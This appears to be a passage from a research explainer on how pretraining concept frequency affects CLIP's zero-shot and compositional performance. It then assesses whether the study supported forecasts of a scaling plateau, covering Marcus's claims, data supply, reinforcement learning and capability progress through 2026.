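Real generalization could also produce this pattern. A model that has learned to recognize Volvos, sedans and 1990s cars might identify a "1993 Volvo 240 Sedan" without having seen the full name, and it would learn more of these parts from a larger dataset. But generalization would hardly make unseen concepts easier than seen ones, unless the zero-count concepts come from easier tests. Researchers could separate the explanations by searching LAION-400M again with looser matching, or by deleting every example of some concepts and retraining the model.

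### New combinations of familiar concepts

A model may recognize both tench and hats without having been trained on an image of a tench in a hat. Udandarao and colleagues studied only individual concepts and identified such combinations as an open question. Three of them later co-wrote *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), which used the same counting method to find test images and captions whose objects each appear in a model's training data but never all together. These made up 17–44% of the caption-to-image searches, depending on the dataset.

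CLIP found the right image for these new combinations about as often as for familiar ones. When it searched for captions from images, it did slightly worse on new combinations. In both directions, the geometric mean of the objects' frequencies predicted success:

*f*(average) = (*f*₁ · *f*₂ · … · *f*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

If one object has 100 examples and another has 10,000, their geometric mean is 1,000, while their ordinary average is 5,050. A rare object therefore lowers the result sharply. Wiedemer and colleagues chose the geometric mean because a search for two objects succeeds only if the model can find both, so the chances multiply.

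The title "No 'Zero-Shot' Without Exponential Data" fits single concepts much better than combinations. The 945 nouns in these tests can form about 446,000 pairs, and no dataset could supply many examples of every one. If Wiedemer and colleagues are right, the need for exponential data applies to learning each object, and the model can then combine the objects it has learned without seeing many examples of each pair.

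The test is fairly lenient, however. A combination of four objects counts as new even if every pair among them appeared in the training data, and some combinations counted as new may have been there undetected. The study also covers only objects, so it doesn't test whether a model can match attributes to them, such as identifying whether the dog or the ball in a picture is red.

A stricter test gave a less favourable result. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* measures how unusual a pair is with pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two words appear together with how often they would by chance:

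PMI(*a*, *b*) = log [ *p*(*a*, *b*) / (*p*(*a*) · *p*(*b*)) ]

The formula divides by the frequency of each word, so a low value means an odd pairing, not just two rare words. Helen Qu and Sang Michael Xie generated 200,000 images, each showing an ImageNet object with something else. A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M was 14 points less accurate at naming the object in the most unusual 5% of pairs than in the most usual 5%. Larger models narrowed the gap only from 14.8 to 13.4 points.

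The image generator may have rendered unusual pairs less well, which would exaggerate the effect. But Qu and Xie also pasted small pictures of other objects into real ImageNet photographs, and the gap on those was still 10 points. Training the model further on such edited photographs cut this gap to 1 point but made little difference on the generated images.

The two studies are compatible. Wiedemer and colleagues used ordinary photographs, whose combinations are mostly plausible even when they are new, while Qu and Xie looked for pairs that seldom go together. The 14-point drop is substantial, but the model still named many of the objects in the oddest pairs. CLIP can combine concepts it has learned, but it does so less well when the combination is strange.

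Matching attributes to objects, as with the red ball, is harder. According to *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026), this is because the encoders, the networks that turn images and text into numbers, discard the information needed to learn such links. The paper's method also matches short parts of a caption, each about one concept, to the image. This improved results without making the finished model slower to run.

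## What did readers conclude about scaling, and how have their forecasts fared?

When the preprint appeared, AI companies were spending heavily on the assumption that more data and computing power would keep improving their models. Several readers took the log-linear trend as evidence that this approach would soon stop working.

Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, drew the boldest conclusion in an April 2024 blog post titled "Breaking news: Scaling will never get us to AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. Marcus has argued since 1998 that neural networks have trouble generalizing beyond the space around their training examples. In the post, he predicted diminishing returns, wrote that the demand for data would "sooner or later" exceed the supply, and concluded that AGI would need other approaches.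 He gave no dates for these predictions. He also conceded that current models are not literally look-up tables and "can generalize to some degree".

In May 2024 Mike Pound, a computer scientist at the University of Nottingham, discussed the paper in a Computerphile video on YouTube titled "Has Generative AI Already Peaked?". Its description included the phrase "diminishing returns from larger and larger generative AI models". The University of Nottingham's *Have we reached peak generative AI* links to a France 24 television programme of 17 May about whether AI would keep getting smarter without a major breakthrough in the underlying models.

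Some readers changed their expectations about AI as a whole. One took the paper to mean that AGI was unlikely without significant algorithmic breakthroughs. Another, who also cited research on data limits, now expected both the risks and benefits of AI to arrive much later.

Udandarao and colleagues themselves made no forecast about AGI or a peak. They expected vision-language models of any design to need exponential data, and wrote that the key to zero-shot generalization under large-scale training "remains to be found". But they also cited earlier research in which careful pruning of the training data beat the usual scaling laws.

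Udandarao kept to this narrower reading in a December 2024 interview with Voxel51, which makes software for managing image data. Voxel51's *The NeurIPS 2024 Preshow* (2024) reports Udandarao's interest in balanced datasets, retrieval and more efficient learning, but doesn't report any prediction that progress would stop. The article gets the main result backwards when it states that higher concept frequency "exponentially boosts model performance".

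### Hadn't scaling laws already shown this?

A reader of Marcus's post asked what was new, since scaling laws already implied diminishing returns. The best-known of these laws date from 2020, when researchers at OpenAI found that a language model's prediction error falls as a power of the amount of training data:

error ∝ *D*^(−α)

Here *D* is the amount of data and α is a small positive number. If α is 0.1, close to the value they found, each tenfold increase in data cuts the error by about 21%. So the reader was right that researchers already knew each additional example helps less than the one before.

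But a scaling law of this kind describes the average error over a dataset, which hides the differences in performance between concepts that Udandarao and colleagues showed. Because web datasets have similar long tails of rare concepts, adding more of the same data will probably leave models worst at the same concepts.

### Does a log-linear trend lead to a plateau?

Accuracy on a concept rises only with the logarithm of its frequency, so equal gains require ever larger amounts of data. The argument for a plateau is that the supply of data is limited, so improvement must eventually stop.

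One problem is that the trend comes from comparing common and rare concepts within a single dataset, not from comparing a small dataset with a large one. For the ViT-L-14, the measured slope was about 6 points per tenfold increase in frequency, so moving from LAION-400M to LAION-2B, which has five times as much data, should add roughly 4 points. The actual gain was 4.4 points on Let It Wag! and 2.5 on ImageNet.

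That is fairly close, but in other comparisons the predicted gain is far too high or far too low. Wang and colleagues gained only 0.7 points on ImageNet by going from 10 billion to 100 billion image-text pairs. The ViT-B-16's accuracy on concepts with up to ten recorded examples was 40 points higher with LAION-400M than with CC-3M, although the line for CC-3M predicts no gain when the count stays the same. The slope within a dataset therefore does not reliably predict the effect of using a larger one.

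Even if the slope did carry over, the trend alone would not produce a plateau. At 6 points per tenfold increase, doubling the data every year adds

6 × log₁₀(2) ≈ 1.8 points a year

and it adds the same 1.8 points in the tenth year as in the first. The cost of each gain rises quickly, but the gains themselves stay constant as long as the data keep doubling.

The limit on supply then sets how far this can go. If *S* is the total supply and *D* is the amount a developer already uses, the gain still available is

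*b* · log₁₀(*S* / *D*)

where *b* is the slope. With ten times as much data still to be had, this comes to 6 points, and annual doubling would use it up in about 3.3 years. This is a serious constraint for a developer who changes nothing except the size of the dataset.

In practice, developers change many other things too. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) measured the separate contributions of better data and better models to improvements in language models between 2019 and 2025. For each year, they took a published model recipe and a public text collection, then trained models using different combinations of recipe and collection. The 2019 collection, OpenWebText, contained about 9 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from pages that Reddit users had recommended. The 2025 recipes and collections drew on far larger web crawls and used trained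 classifiers to choose the most useful text.

Patel and Han found that newer data had reduced the computation a model needs to reach a given score on ten fairly easy tests by a factor of 12.0, and newer models had reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they reduced it about 44-fold. Better data selection can therefore produce some of the gains that, according to the plateau argument, require more data. The differences between training sets on Let It Wag! also suggest this.

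These figures come from small training runs of up to 10¹⁹ operations. Patel and Han think that data quality may matter less for large models, which have room for a lot of mediocre text. Their 3.7-fold figure may also be too low for large models, because many algorithmic improvements help little at small scale and more as computing power grows (Davidson, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, 2026).

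### Do language models show the same trend?

Pound asked about generative AI in general and Marcus made a claim about AGI, but the study tested only CLIP models and image generators. Extending its findings to language models is reasonable for factual knowledge. Kandpal and colleagues had already found a similar pattern in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023). Models answered a question much more accurately when many training documents mentioned both its subject and its answer. The researchers also removed relevant documents and trained a model again, and its accuracy on the affected questions fell, which is direct evidence of cause and effect.

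The evidence on reasoning is less clear. Razeghi and colleagues found in 2022 that language models did better at arithmetic when the numbers were common in the training data. Udandarao and colleagues also cite research by McCoy and colleagues, who found language models more reliable on tasks and answers that are more probable given their training data. Both results suggest that frequency affects more than factual recall. But both studies tested models that predate current methods of training for reasoning, and neither provides a slope for forecasting progress.

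Those methods rely on reinforcement learning. A model attempts many problems, an automatic check marks the answers, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. The model produces much of the training material itself, so it is less limited by the number of worked examples on the web. A log-linear trend in image recognition is therefore little guide to how much these methods can improve a model.

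The effect is large. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, compares models' pretraining loss (their average error at predicting text before any reinforcement learning) with their scores on an index of general capability. The OpenAI models in the comparison show the difference most clearly.

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index |
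|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The reasoning model o1 scores 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o, though both have the same pretraining loss. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than GPT-4o, o1 and o3, but scores 12 points lower than o3. Scores rose from 130 to 140 across three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, 3.5 to 3.7, with almost no change in loss. A forecast based only on pretraining would have missed these gains.

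### How much data is left?

The best-known estimate of the supply of text is from June 2024, when Villalobos and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI put the usable stock of public human-written text at around 300 trillion tokens. They expected developers to start training on all of it between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued.

That period has now begun, and the largest training sets may be nearing the limit. Patel and Han describe large models taking in "hundreds of trillions of tokens". They also point out that "we're not generating more internet", and that developers can improve a fixed collection only so far by selecting from it. Whether progress in pretraining slows may then depend on synthetic data, which is text that AI models write for training other models. Patel and Han did not test how well it works, but they say they have no active reason to think its gains are limited.

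Developers can also reuse data. With web text, the first few repetitions are almost as good as new data and later ones add little, at least with ordinary training methods. Satheesh, Mandal and colleagues at Q Labs (2026) got much more out of limited scientific data, where new examples are expensive. In *Towards Universal Data-Efficient Pretraining*, their models matched standard models trained on up to 56 times as much unique data for molecules, and up to 24 times as much for DNA and crystal structures.

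Their method divides one training run into 64 cycles, saves a copy of the model after each, and averages the predictions of all the copies. The model also passes its data through the same layers several times, which adds computation without adding parameters that could memorize the training set.

A 24-fold saving in data is equivalent to doubling the dataset more than four times. But it requires extra computation, both for training and for running 64 copies of the model. The experiments were also small, and one of the molecular runs used only 20 million unique tokens. Nobody has shown a saving of this size on a web-scale collection. Still, the result suggests that better methods can partly make up for a shortage of data, which weakens the assumption that a fixed supply of data implies a fixed limit on performance.

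### What happened after April 2024?

Generative AI did not peak in 2024. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, the month the preprint and Marcus's post appeared.

Epoch AI notes that the change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and reinforcement learning. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist examined the companies separately in November 2026 and found that the 2024 change came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed a similar doubling of pace only in late 2025. Nostalgebraist suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning may explain both changes, and that Anthropic adopted it later. If so, much of the acceleration came from a method that the CLIP study did not cover.

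Pretraining has kept improving too. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's pretraining losses since GPT-3.5. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. This means the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token rose from about 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

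Most of that improvement is recent. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Raschka, in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), considers the curve conclusive evidence that pre-training has not plateaued.

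The curve rules out a plateau at OpenAI so far, but it is weaker evidence about the log-linear trend. The test data are code from OpenAI's own codebase, so a larger share of code in the training mix could lower the loss without improving results on rare birds or aircraft. The curve also plots loss against time, not against data or computing power, and Raschka would like to see the latter. A company that increased its inputs fast enough could show rapid progress over time even with steeply diminishing returns.

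Greater inputs probably explain only part of the progress. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that much of the recent gain in capabilities came from better algorithms, not just more computing power, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. The readers who said in 2024 that progress would need better algorithms were therefore partly right, but they were wrong to expect those algorithms to take a long time.

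The mathematical results Pachocki describes are hard to reconcile with the view that models can't go far beyond their training examples. The model had surely learned from many existing proofs, but the proof of a new result could not have been among them.

None of this refutes the trend that Udandarao and colleagues measured. CLIP models still do worse on rare concepts than on common ones, and a language model can prove a theorem but still answer questions about an obscure person poorly. Readers went wrong when they inferred a limit on the whole field from a trend within particular training sets.

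### Marcus's later position

Marcus had predicted that scaling would never lead to AGI, a different claim from a peak in 2024, and he has since made it more precise. He argued in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (Marcus, 2025) that "pure scaling", adding data and computing power and little else, had failed. He cited as evidence Grok 3, which still made basic errors despite using 15 times the computing power of Grok 2. He accepted that letting models reason for longer would help for a while, but expected the gains mainly in mathematics and programming, where developers can generate large amounts of verified data. He added that scaling "may be part of the solution".

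Some of this has held up well. Reinforcement learning did become central, and models have since produced groundbreaking results in mathematics. But he also wrote that extra reasoning time was "probably not enough to rescue" generative AI, and progress has since been much faster than that suggests. His claim about pure scaling is hard to test now because the leading developers have combined larger models with new algorithms, better data and reinforcement learning.

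In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), Marcus relied on multiple reports to call OpenAI's new model "a genuine advance". ARC Prize, which tests reasoning in unfamiliar environments, had found that the model writes compact symbolic descriptions of the environments it explores. Marcus had campaigned for symbolic world models for nearly a decade and described this as "*extraordinarily* vindicating".

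That is a fair point about the usefulness of such descriptions. Whether it also supports his criticism of neural networks depends on how the model came to write them. If a neural network learned to write them in training, the result is at least as much evidence against his doubts as for them. Marcus regrets that so little is known about how the system works.

Marcus still doubts that the ability is robust, expects many problems on open-ended real-world tasks, and does not think success on these tests proves AGI. At the end of 2024 he made a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage about ten difficult tasks. As of September 2026, as far as Marcus knew, no AI had succeeded at any of them.
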